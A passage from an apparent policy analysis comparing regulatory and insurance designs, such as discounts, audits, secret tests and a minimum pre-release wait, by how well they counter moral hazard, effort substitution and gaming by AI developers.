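The benefit of a wait depends on how people use it. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave companies that run critical infrastructure early access so that they could repair their systems before similar models became widely available. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 423 security fixes that month with help from Mythos, compared with 258 in all of 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. That wait was voluntary and had a clear purpose, whereas a developer legally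 required to wait could spend the 60 days on marketing. It could also declare a model finished early and keep improving it during the wait, so the rule would need a precise starting point, such as the date the developer gave evaluators a version it could no longer change.

### Which distortion does each design address?

| Design | Moral hazard | Effort substitution | Gaming | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
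| Smaller discount | No | Yes | Slightly, since there is less to gain | Hidden work stays low if cover is generous |
| Larger retained loss | Yes | Indirectly, because the best discount is smaller | No | The firm cannot pay its share |
| Experience rating | Yes | Partly, since preventing any claim pays | Partly, but it rewards hiding incidents | Disasters that have not happened |
| Secret or changing tests | No | Only between tasks that some test measures | Yes | Firms that hardly mind risk |
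| Audit after good results | Partly | Yes | Partly | Auditors cannot tell good research from bad |
| Evaluators with deep access | Partly | Yes | Partly | Too few experts, or lenient ones |
| Mutual insurer | Yes, if it has few members | Yes, if members can judge research | Partly | Secrecy between rivals, and low standards under negligence |
| Research funded from outside | No | Yes, for researchers outside the developer | No | Grants replace the developer's own spending |
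| Minimum wait before release | No | Yes, for delay itself | No | Developers start the clock early or waste the time |
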